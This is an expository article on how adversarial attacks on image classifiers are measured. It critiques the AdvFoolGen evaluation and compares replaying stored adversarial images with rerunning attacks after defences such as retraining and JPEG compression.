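# Measuring an adversarial attack by reattacking a defended network

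## Adversarial attacks, defences and the fooling ratio

An adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning system, usually very slightly, so that the system returns a wrong answer. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Researchers commonly rate an attack by its fooling ratio, the share of test images whose predicted label the attack changes. Many attacks score above 90% on an ordinary network, so the ratio does little to distinguish them. Some evaluators therefore apply a defence to the network, attack it again and rate the attack by the new fooling ratio. Ding, Thakur and Li rated their own attack this way in *AdvFoolGen* (2020).

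The second figure is harder to interpret than the first because it depends on when the evaluator made the second batch of adversarial images and how much the attacker knew about the defence.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network return a different label. They found one for every sample on every network they studied, and people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong left none.

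Write $h(x)$ for the label that a network gives to image $x$. In the definition of Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$h(x') \neq h(x) \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \leq \rho .$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two images, and $\rho$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Three distances are widely used, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes all three. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can change every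 pixel, but none by more than 3% of the range. None of the three distances matches human perception perfectly.

A fooling ratio is hard to interpret without the attack's budget. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) raised the budget of a simple attack to 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero, but people could not recognise the pictures either. The paper's other experiments used budgets of 16 or less.

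### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its parameters (the numbers that training sets), and so can compute anything the network's owner can. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Some black-box attackers send queries to the network and study its outputs, while others develop the attack on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target.

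"Gray-box" attacks fall between white-box and black-box, but papers define the term differently. Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters, while Guo and colleagues assume one who knows both and is ignorant only of the defence. Only the second attacker can compute the network's exact gradients, which makes it much more powerful. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) uses "restricted knowledge white-box" instead of "gray-box".

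### The attacks that recur

Nearly all of these attacks use the network's gradient. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss fastest. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the pixels so that the loss rises.

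The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it as a cheap replacement for the slow search of 2013:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters, $y$ the true label and $\epsilon$ the $L_\infty$ budget. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down.

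The iterated form, due to Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the image whenever it strays outside the budget. Projected gradient descent is the same procedure under its name from optimisation theory. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points inside the budget, with the update

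$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

in which $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the operation that returns a stray image to the allowed set.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as if it were linear near the current image. It computes the shortest step to the nearest boundary between labels, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes, usually within three rounds. The resulting perturbation is small but not provably the smallest that would change the label.

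The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow but very effective. It searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$. The first term is the size of the perturbation. The function $f$ is zero or less exactly when the network returns the label the attacker wants, and a search over $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that, when added to images, changes the label a classifier gives to most of them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through a set of images and, whenever the pattern did not yet change an image's label, adding to it the smallest further change that would. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 10 out of 255, the patterns fooled six ImageNet classifiers on 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen photographs.

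An attacker can train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations or whole images. Once trained, the generator needs almost no computation for each new attack. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Thakur, Ding and Li, 2020) uses a recurring method of this kind, Generative Adversarial Perturbations, to turn a random pattern into a universal perturbation.

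These methods optimise different things, and the fooling ratio often doesn't show this difference. The gradient sign methods and universal perturbations do as much damage as they can within a fixed budget. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that flips the label, and continue until it flips. Their fooling ratio on an undefended network is therefore almost always near 100%, and the size of the change is the informative figure. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's $L_2$ norm, while the fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to fool 90% of images. An image altered by the smallest change also lies only just across the decision boundary, so a slight shift of the boundary can restore the original label. To compare attacks at equal strength, Guo and colleagues scaled the Carlini-Wagner perturbations up to a set size, which in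 effect turned a smallest-change attack into a fixed-budget one.

### The defences

Retraining on stored images is the simplest defence. The defender runs an attack on the training images, stores the results, gives each the label of its original, and trains the network again on the old and new images. Thakur and colleagues added up to 50,000 adversarial images to the 50,000 originals of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The defender does not update the stored images as the network changes.

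In adversarial training the defender computes new adversarial images against the current network at every step. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with a particular attack, and the protection may be no better than that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method, and Mądry's group used projected gradient descent. Some writers use "adversarial training" more loosely. In their survey, Akhtar and colleagues define it to cover training on any set that contains adversarial examples, including stored ones.

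Training on adversarial examples began as a way to reduce clean error, the share of unaltered test images that a network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training data, continually replacing part of the pool, and reported a clean error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with only standard regularisation.

Input preprocessing leaves the network alone and alters the picture before classification, in the hope of wiping out the perturbation. Guo and colleagues tried five transformations:

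- averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops
- cutting the colour depth to 3 bits
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimisation, which keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest picture that fits them
- image quilting, which reassembles the picture from small patches of clean photographs

All of these transformations also degrade clean images, and a network that has never seen degraded images makes more mistakes on them. A further defence is therefore to apply the same transformation to the training set and retrain the network on it.

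### The fooling ratio and its relatives

For $N$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and their attacked versions $x_1', \dots, x_N'$, the fooling ratio is

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_n') \neq h(x_n)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label changed and 0 if not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the term in this sense for universal perturbations. The true label does not appear in the formula.

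Two related measures do use it. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attacker perturbs all 100. Of the 90, 45 now get a wrong label. Of the 10 that were already wrong, 4 get a different wrong label and 6 keep the same one.

| Measure | What it counts | This attack | An attack that changes no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | Changed labels, among all images | 49/100 = 49% | 0% |
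| Attack success rate | Newly wrong labels, among images first classified correctly | 45/90 = 50% | 0% |
| One minus robust accuracy | Wrong labels, among all images | 55/100 = 55% | 10% |

The choice of measure hardly matters when the attack is strong, because the three figures lie close together, but it matters a great deal against a good defence. An attack with no effect still scores 10% on the last measure, because the network's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attack. Carlini and Wagner make the same point about their own attacks, noting that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack on the other 20% of images is to change nothing. Clean error is thus an approximate minimum for any score that uses true labels. A score can fall below it if perturbations happen to move misclassified images to the right label.

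You cannot tell from the name which measure a paper has used. The survey by Akhtar and colleagues defines the fooling ratio as the percentage of adversarial images with an incorrect prediction, which is the last row of the table. Guo and colleagues call the first row the "success rate". The formula in *AdvFoolGen* compares the new label with a symbol that Ding and colleagues describe there as the original image's predicted label and elsewhere as its true label. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 7.6% before retraining, and the five older attacks scored between 8.2% and 9.9% after it. If the formula used true labels and retraining barely changed the clean error, ordinary mistakes account for most of each score and the attacks had almost no effect.

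One way to avoid the floor is to exclude the images that would cause it. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints and classified the photographs. Among images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, their "destruction rate" is the share that it classifies correctly again after printing and photographing.

### Four ways to attack a second time

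Once the defence is in place, the evaluator has to get adversarial images from somewhere.

| Second attack | What the attacker knows | When the attacker makes the images |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The original network only | Before the defence exists |
| Rerun | The changed network and its gradients; the algorithm makes no allowance for the defence | After the defence, against the changed network |
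| Adaptive | The changed network and every detail of the defence | After the defence, with an algorithm designed to beat it |
| Transfer | Another network, the surrogate, but not the target | At any time, without using the target |

Strictly speaking, replay is a transfer attack whose surrogate is an earlier version of the target network. It should have a separate row because a defender who retrains on stored images has often trained on images that the same attack produced against the same network.

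Early papers already contain most of these designs, though seldom as a deliberate comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of fast gradient sign images. After adversarial training, the error rate was 17.9% on images from a fresh run of the attack and 19.6% on images made using the ordinary network. Clean error was under 1%, so baseline mistakes don't explain these results. The images made using the ordinary network fooled the defended network slightly more often, which means that the fresh attack missed some adversarial images. One possible cause is gradient masking, in which the gradients are no longer useful for finding such images.

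Defended networks gave mixed results when attacked again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that after five extra passes of training on perturbed photographs, a newly computed universal perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. In the previous year's DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign images, then measured its robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method overstated the improvement, and DeepFool showed a loss of robustness after the first pass that the fast gradient sign method did not.

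Adapting an attack to a defence can completely reverse the result of rerunning an existing attack. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened outputs of a first, had stopped the standard attacks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced this to the very large numbers that distillation feeds into the network's final layer. An unmodified attack failed on a distilled MNIST network, but when they scaled those numbers down inside the attack and made two other minor changes, they got the label they wanted on 96.4% of images.

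Researchers have studied the transfer of adversarial examples between networks since the field began, and its success varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial digits between six small models and found error rates from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. Transfer attacks are usually a weaker test than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

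## Experiments that replay stored adversarial images on a retrained network

An attack can fool a network on nearly every image by exploiting that network's peculiarities, then lose its effect once the network changes. Ding and colleagues based their argument against the initial fooling ratio on this possibility. They wrote that an attacker who can fool a network once but fails under one simple defence "is not a strong attacker". They added that the initial ratio gives no information about how varied the attacking images are, although varied images are harder for a defender to learn.

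The argument matters in practice because the owner of a working classifier will retrain it from time to time and may start compressing incoming pictures. If an attacker's images stop working after any such change, an initial success rate of 100% is of little use to the attacker. An attack that initially succeeds on 70% of images and still fools the changed network on 40% could do more damage over the classifier's life. Whether AdvFoolGen is such an attack depends on where Ding and colleagues got the images for the second round and what they counted as fooling.

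### How AdvFoolGen makes its images

AdvFoolGen is a generator that turns a photograph into an adversarial image. Its input has four channels, three for the photograph's colours and one for random grey noise with values between 0 and 0.1. An encoder reduces this input to the mean and spread of a probability distribution. The generator draws a random sample from that distribution, and a decoder expands it into a new colour picture. Because of the noise and the random draw, the same photograph gives a different result each time.

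Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{re} + \beta L_{S} + \gamma L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{af}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\lambda = 1 .$$

The first term, $L_{re}$, keeps the encoder's distribution close to a standard Gaussian. The similarity loss $L_S$ is the $L_2$ distance between the new picture and the photograph. $L_{GAN}$ comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and it falls as the two become harder to distinguish. The fooling loss $L_{af}$ pushes the target network's output simultaneously towards the two labels with the lowest scores for the photograph. Ding and colleagues wanted the pictures to land near the boundary between those two labels, where natural photographs rarely fall.

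The resulting images keep some of the photograph's colours and shapes but look plainly different from it. Ding and colleagues call them AdvFool images and place them between ordinary adversarial images and "fooling images". The term "fooling images" comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved patterns that people cannot recognise but that a network labels as a familiar object with more than 99% confidence.

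It is unclear how much the attacker must know about the target network. Ding and colleagues called AdvFoolGen a black-box attack in the 2020 version, but dropped the label from the abstract of the 2021 workshop paper. They state in both versions that the method doesn't need the target's parameters or gradients. However, the fooling loss contains the target's output, and training a generator on such a loss usually means passing gradients back through the target.

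### The CIFAR-10 results

Ding and colleagues compared AdvFoolGen with five existing attacks on VGG-19, a standard image classifier with 92.42% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. They tested the attacks first on this network and then under five defences. For plain retraining, they added as many adversarial images from each existing attack as there were original images. The bit-depth defences reduced the colour depth to 3 or 8 bits per channel before retraining the network, and the JPEG defence compressed the images at quality 75 before retraining. All figures are fooling ratios in percent. AdvFoolGen's figures are ranges because its ratio varied with how many epochs (passes through the training data) its generator had been trained for.

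| Attack | Initial | Retraining | Adversarial training | 3-bit | 8-bit | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 92.8 | 9.8 | 35.9 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 99 | 8.2 | 39.3 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| DeepFool | 99 | 9.9 | 26.5 | 14.6 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 9.2 | 41.3 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | 82 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 19.9 |
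| AdvFoolGen | 68.5–78.4 | 27.3–58.1 | 59.6–65.3 | 37.1–52.8 | 24.8–35.4 | 24.4–50.6 |

Retraining reverses the ranking of the attacks, with AdvFoolGen moving from last to first in every column. Carlini-Wagner's success rate falls from 100% to 9.2% after plain retraining. Ding and colleagues conclude that its images overfit the target network, so a few changes to the network are enough to defeat them.

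They also cite the fast gradient sign method as an attack with a low initial ratio that holds up well. The table offers little support for this, since Generative Adversarial Perturbations has the lowest initial ratio of the five older attacks, and the fast gradient sign method leads that group only in the two bit-depth columns.

Ding and colleagues attribute the survival of their AdvFool images to the variety of those images. They made a two-dimensional plot of the features that VGG-19 computes just before its final layer. The Carlini-Wagner images formed a small cluster away from the natural photographs. The AdvFool images spread out between the classes, and the sets from two epochs did not fully overlap.

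A second piece of evidence is weaker. Ding and colleagues estimated the distribution of the encoder's outputs at several epochs and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these distributions, which is zero when they are identical. For the encoder means at epochs 120 and 180, the 2020 version gives $4.91 \times 10^{10}$. Two bell curves of equal width would have to lie about 300,000 standard deviations apart to differ by that much, yet Ding and colleagues describe the difference between their plotted curves as minute. The huge values probably come from the estimation method. They also say that fooling increases with the gap between the epochs used for retraining and for the attack, but they give no fooling ratios for pairs of epochs.

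### Evidence that the baseline images were old ones

Ding and colleagues do not say plainly whether they recomputed the five older attacks after each defence. Their wording suggests that they did not, because they describe the Carlini-Wagner images, rather than the attack, as failing after a few changes to the network. The scores also suggest this, because they are so close to the clean error.

The companion paper by the same three researchers provides much stronger evidence. For each attack, Thakur and colleagues reported how accurately the retrained network classified adversarial images from the batch prepared for retraining and testing, and separately reported the fooling ratio when they ran the attack again. For all four attacks that appear in both papers, the accuracy in one paper and the "fooling ratio after retraining" in the other add up to exactly 100%.

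| Attack | Accuracy on prepared adversarial images (Thakur and colleagues) | Fooling ratio after retraining (Ding and colleagues) | Clean error of the retrained network | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 90.24% | 9.76% | 7.55% | 2.2 points |
| DeepFool | 90.13% | 9.87% | 7.98% | 1.9 points |
| Carlini-Wagner | 90.80% | 9.20% | 7.63% | 1.6 points |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | 91.09% | 8.91% | 7.75% | 1.2 points |

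The retraining column is therefore almost certainly a replay, though this is an inference from matching numbers. The two papers name different networks, VGG16 and VGG-19, but they also report the same initial fooling ratios for all four attacks.

The match also shows that Ding and colleagues used true labels here, so the scores include the network's errors on clean images. Subtracting that error rate leaves about two points or less for each attack. The older attacks differ too little in this column to be ranked.

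When the attacks were run again on the retrained networks of Thakur and colleagues, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each fooled the networks on 99% of images, a very different result from replaying the stored images. It is therefore fair to say that the stored Carlini-Wagner images overfit, but misleading to say so of the attack, because an attacker who has the new network can compute another image just across its decision boundary.

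The adversarial training column is harder to interpret because Ding and colleagues report neither the attack and budget they trained against nor the trained network's clean error. The scores of 26.5% for DeepFool and 41.3% for Carlini-Wagner do not look like results of fresh runs, because both algorithms normally continue until the label flips. They more likely replayed stored images here too, but without the clean error nobody can tell how much of these scores the attacks caused.

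### New images for one attack only

AdvFoolGen had an easier test. Ding and colleagues retrained the network on AdvFool images and reported about 95% accuracy on AdvFool test images, so about 5% fooled it. Yet the table gives fooling rates of 27.3% to 58.1%. These results are compatible if the 5% comes from the generator that produced the training images and the higher rates come from generators at other epochs. Ding and colleagues describe attacking with images from different epochs, and their workshop poster lists varying the epoch as their method for obtaining diverse sets.

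On this reading, a like-for-like replay of AdvFoolGen would score near 5%, below all five older attacks. The retrained network had learned the AdvFool images it was trained on about as well as any others. The higher range measures how well the defence extends to variants the defender has not seen.

That is reasonable to measure, and arguably closer to what a real defender faces. But the older attacks can also produce variants. The evaluator could change the step size of the iterated attack, or make Carlini-Wagner search for images further beyond the boundary, and keep the resulting images out of the retraining set. Ding and colleagues report no such test for the other five attacks.

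A defender could retrain on AdvFool images from several epochs at once. The AdvFool paper reports that adding images from more epochs significantly reduced accuracy on both the original and the AdvFool images, but it gives no figures for the decline. If the result holds, training on such varied images lowers the defended network's accuracy. The one clean accuracy the paper reports after retraining on AdvFool images is 88.05%, more than four points below the original network's. In Thakur and colleagues' experiments, retraining on the older attacks barely reduced clean accuracy.

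### The eleventh class

An AdvFool image looks so unlike its original that its correct label is open to dispute. Ding and colleagues tried three ways of labelling the images for retraining. The first gave each image the label of its original. The second created ten new classes, one for the AdvFool images of each original class. With both methods, the network classified only about 25% of AdvFool test images correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped significantly. The third method, which put all AdvFool images into a single eleventh class, reached about 95%.

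The reported AdvFoolGen results use the eleventh class, and every AdvFool image that the network did not put there counts as a success for the attack. The count therefore includes images that the network labelled correctly. Suppose a retrained network receives 100 AdvFool images. It puts 60 in the eleventh class, gives 25 the label of the original photograph and gives 15 some other label. The eleventh-class rule yields a fooling ratio of 40%, but only the 15 harmed the defender, since the network detected 60 and classified 25 correctly. Under the usual formula, which counts every changed label, the ratio would be 75%, because a move to the eleventh class is also a change.

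Ding and colleagues do not report how many of the images that missed the eleventh class were labeled correctly, so the size of the overcount is unknown. It can be roughly estimated from the undefended network, where between 22% and 31% of AdvFool images kept their original label. If a quarter of the missed images also kept theirs, the range of 27.3% to 58.1% would shrink to about 20% to 44%. That would still be well above the rates for the older attacks, so the counting rule alone does not explain the gap.

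Nguyen and colleagues used an earlier form of this method. They added a class for fooling images, retrained the network and then evolved new images against it. An extra class suits these images because an unrecognisable pattern has no correct label among the original classes. On MNIST, the retrained network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but evolution soon found new ones that it labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. New images still fooled the network after fifteen rounds, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set.

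On ImageNet the same defence worked much better. The median confidence that evolved images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 patterns from an unrelated website in the new class, so what it had learned applied beyond its training images. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. How well an extra class works therefore depends on how much the attacking images differ from the rest of the data. A defence that works on stored images may still fail on new ones.

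### Unequal doses and an unlimited budget

Ding and colleagues retrained the network on far fewer AdvFool images than images from any other attack. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 AdvFool images, a tenth of the 50,000 used for each older attack. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they used 500 AdvFool images, according to their supplement, a two-hundredth of the 100,000 used for each older attack. The AdvFool counts follow from the extra class, since each equals the size of one ordinary class in its dataset.

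How much the dose matters can be estimated from the experiments of Thakur and colleagues, who varied it for two attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Adversarial images in retraining | Error on prepared gradient sign images | Error on prepared Generative Adversarial Perturbations images |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 25,000 | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| 12,500 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 9,000 | 13.9% | 13.4% |

Cutting the dose from 50,000 images to 9,000 raised the error by about four points. At 5,000 it would presumably rise further, but probably not to AdvFoolGen's 27% or more. The dose is a minor flaw on CIFAR-10, but it could matter more on TinyImageNet, where Thakur and colleagues never used fewer than 25,000 images. Nguyen and colleagues found that on ImageNet the extra class protected the network only once that class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class.

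The perturbation budget makes a larger difference. The two gradient sign attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.07 of the brightness range, about 18 steps out of 255. AdvFoolGen had no such limit, only a similarity term in its loss, which training can trade off against the other three terms. Ding and colleagues argue that people disagree about when two pictures look alike, and that a tight limit confines the attack to a small region that is easy to defend. The second argument applies to every attack, since a larger budget makes any attack harder to stop.

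Unlimited changes can be legitimate. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many real attackers don't need to hide what they did. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match must evade the software that detects copied broadcasts and keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with odd cropping. Visible changes are fair in such a setting, provided that the content survives. It is doubtful that AdvFool images meet this condition, because Ding and colleagues themselves say that people would label them inconsistently. If people cannot agree on what a picture shows, a new label from the network is not clearly an error. If the rules allow visible changes, the other five attacks should be allowed to make them too.

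### TinyImageNet and ordinary mistakes

On TinyImageNet the target was ResNet18, whose first choice is correct for 72.3% of unaltered images (its top-1 accuracy) and wrong for about 28%. The fooling ratios after retraining come from Ding and colleagues. The clean errors come from Thakur and colleagues, whose accuracies on adversarial images again match those ratios, apart from rounding.

| Attack | Initial | After retraining | Clean error of the retrained network | Difference |
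|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 88.6% | 30.8% | 27.7% | 3.1 points |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100% | 40.5% | not reported; 27.7% before retraining | about 13 points |
| DeepFool | 99% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 1.6 points |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.1% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 2.1 points |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | 95.0% | 34.1% | 27.6% | 6.5 points |
| AdvFoolGen | 95.4–97.7% | 43.1–57.2% | does not apply | – |

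After retraining, DeepFool adds less than two percentage points to the clean error on both datasets. The third columns show an error of 29.2% on TinyImageNet and 9.9% on CIFAR-10, but most of that difference comes from the clean error, so those columns alone don't show how well the attack survives retraining. Only the iterated gradient sign attack still adds substantially to the clean error, and only on TinyImageNet.

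AdvFoolGen's score is the percentage of its images that the network places outside the extra class, so the clean error is not a floor for it. Its scores of 43.1% to 57.2% therefore measure a different quantity from the other attacks' 29.2% to 40.5%, although both are reported under the same heading. A score of 30% means that DeepFool had almost no effect, whereas for AdvFoolGen it would mean that 30% of the attacking images went undetected.

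AdvFoolGen's advantage also narrows on this dataset. It scores 40.3% to 66.4% under 3-bit colour and 42.1% to 63.9% under JPEG compression. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest of the six attacks, scores 51.9% and 54.2%, near the middle of each range. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the two attacks are comparable there.

### What the 8-bit column can isolate

CIFAR-10 images already have 8 bits per colour channel, so reducing a clean image to 8 bits changes nothing. Rounding does change an adversarial image in floating-point form, but it moves each pixel by at most half of 1/255, about 0.002 of the brightness range, which is one thirty-fifth of the gradient sign budget. It might undo a few of the smallest DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner perturbations, but it can do very little against the other attacks.

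The column is still useful as an accidental control. The five older attacks average 13.8% on it, compared with 14.6% for 3-bit colour, a far harsher transformation. Since their scores fall just as far when the transformation does almost nothing, the retraining that followed must account for most of the drop. The supplement describes the JPEG defence as retraining on compressed adversarial images. If Ding and colleagues did the same for bit depth, all three columns show results for variants of retraining on stored images.

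AdvFoolGen behaves differently, scoring 24.8% to 35.4% with 8-bit colour and 37.1% to 52.8% with 3-bit colour. The harsher transformation seems to have helped the attack. One plausible reason is that coarse colour makes it harder to distinguish natural photographs from AdvFool images, as the network must do to use the eleventh class. The experiment cannot separate this effect from differences between epochs. It also does not test an attacker who knows the transformation and accounts for it when computing the images.

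### Attackers who cannot update

Replay is the right test when the attacker must commit to an image before the defender acts. Gilmer and colleagues treat the order of moves as a basic rule of the game. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can train on samples from it, and so has a significant advantage whenever the attacker moves first.

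Pictures already on the internet are the clearest case. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter a person's photographs before the person posts them. The alterations are meant to make face recognition systems trained on those photographs misidentify the person. This is poisoning, an attack on the training data, unlike the attacks on finished networks in the AdvFoolGen tables. The timing is the same as in replay, however, because no one can change a photograph after a company has copied it.

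The tools worked against an ordinary system, which had an error rate of 55% to 77% for people who had altered their photographs and 8% for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then ran the tools on photographs of other people and trained the system to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. After this training, the system identified protected users as easily as anyone else. The paper contrasts this defense, which faces a fixed attack, with adversarial training, which has the much harder task of withstanding an attack that changes with the model.

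The defender could also wait for a newer model. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on the one model it targeted. An updated version caused a 100% error rate on its own target but failed on MagFace, a face recognition model published in March 2021. Switching to the second version did not restore the privacy of people who had used the first. When each version had altered half of a user's photographs, the error rate on the second version's own target was only 6%.

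Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found the same thing with ordinary adversarial images. They used projected gradient descent to make images that fooled a group of ImageNet classifiers from around 2015. The images also fooled other models from that period but had almost no effect on later ones. The later models had not become robust in general. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, resisted the old images but was still vulnerable to new ones made against it. The replay result is the one that matters for someone whose photographs are already online, but it is irrelevant for someone who can compute a new image.

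Printed adversarial patches, like stored images, are fixed before a defence is tested. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes 60 printed patches designed to make object detectors report absent objects, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed them in public places, producing 1,011 pictures. The Faster R-CNN detector reported the intended object for 50% of the patches made against it when they were pasted into images digitally, but for only 17% when they were printed and photographed. Across the patches for all three source detectors, the rate of false detections of any kind fell from 77% to 38%. Distance, lighting and camera angle had therefore removed much of the effect before any defence was applied.

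Road signs present some of the same difficulty. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested existing academic attacks on commercial driving systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely cause was that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected.

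Researchers have since used the APRICOT photographs as a stored test set for new defences. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which finds and removes patches before detection, used them for its physical tests and added outlines of every patch to the collection. Such a test fairly measures a defence against patches already on walls and lampposts, but it does not cover an attacker who designs a new patch after studying the defence, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires of an adaptive attack.

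## Experiments that run the attack again on the retrained network

An attacker who can still reach the network after retraining has no reason to reuse old images, so the right test for that attacker is to run the attack again on the retrained network. Thakur and colleagues tested their retrained networks first with prepared images and then with a second attack, which lets readers compare the two tests within a single paper.

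### Two tests of the same retrained network

The figures below are for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 stored images from each attack added to the 50,000 originals.

| Attack | Fooling ratio before retraining | Error on stored images after retraining | Fooling ratio of the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% | 9.9% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 9.2% | 99% |
| Fast gradient sign | 92.8% | 9.8% | 44.7% |
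| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | 82% | 8.9% | 13% |

The last two columns differ for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner because the attacker computed the second batch of images after the retraining. The 9.2% that Ding and colleagues cited against Carlini-Wagner therefore applies only to its stored images. The result was the same on TinyImageNet. The retrained networks classified 70% to 71% of the stored images correctly, close to their accuracy on clean images, but both attacks still had a 99% success rate when run again.

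Thakur and colleagues attribute the 99% to the attacks' access to the retrained network's gradients. They still conclude that retraining is an easy way to defend a network, because they think few real attackers have such access all the time. Their results don't suggest that retraining protects a network whose parameters are public, since anyone can compute its gradients.

The gradient sign result is more informative because that attack had a fixed budget. Its ratio fell by about half and hardly depended on how many stored images went into the retraining. It was 44.7% with 50,000 images and 47.8% with 9,000. The error on prepared images, by contrast, rose by about four points. Learning the stored images more thoroughly therefore gave the network almost no extra protection against new ones.

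### Whether the generator was trained again

The ratio for Generative Adversarial Perturbations fell from 82% to 13% after retraining, which looks like retraining's one clear success, but the attack may not have been rerun on the retrained network. The ratio was higher when the retraining set held fewer adversarial images: 16% with 25,000, 24% with 12,500 and 26% with 9,000. These figures come from a true rerun only if Thakur and colleagues trained the generator again, against the retrained classifier. They never say they did, and their explanation suggests they did not. They attribute the gradient sign method's better score to its access to the new gradients, but a generator trained against the new classifier would have had that access too.

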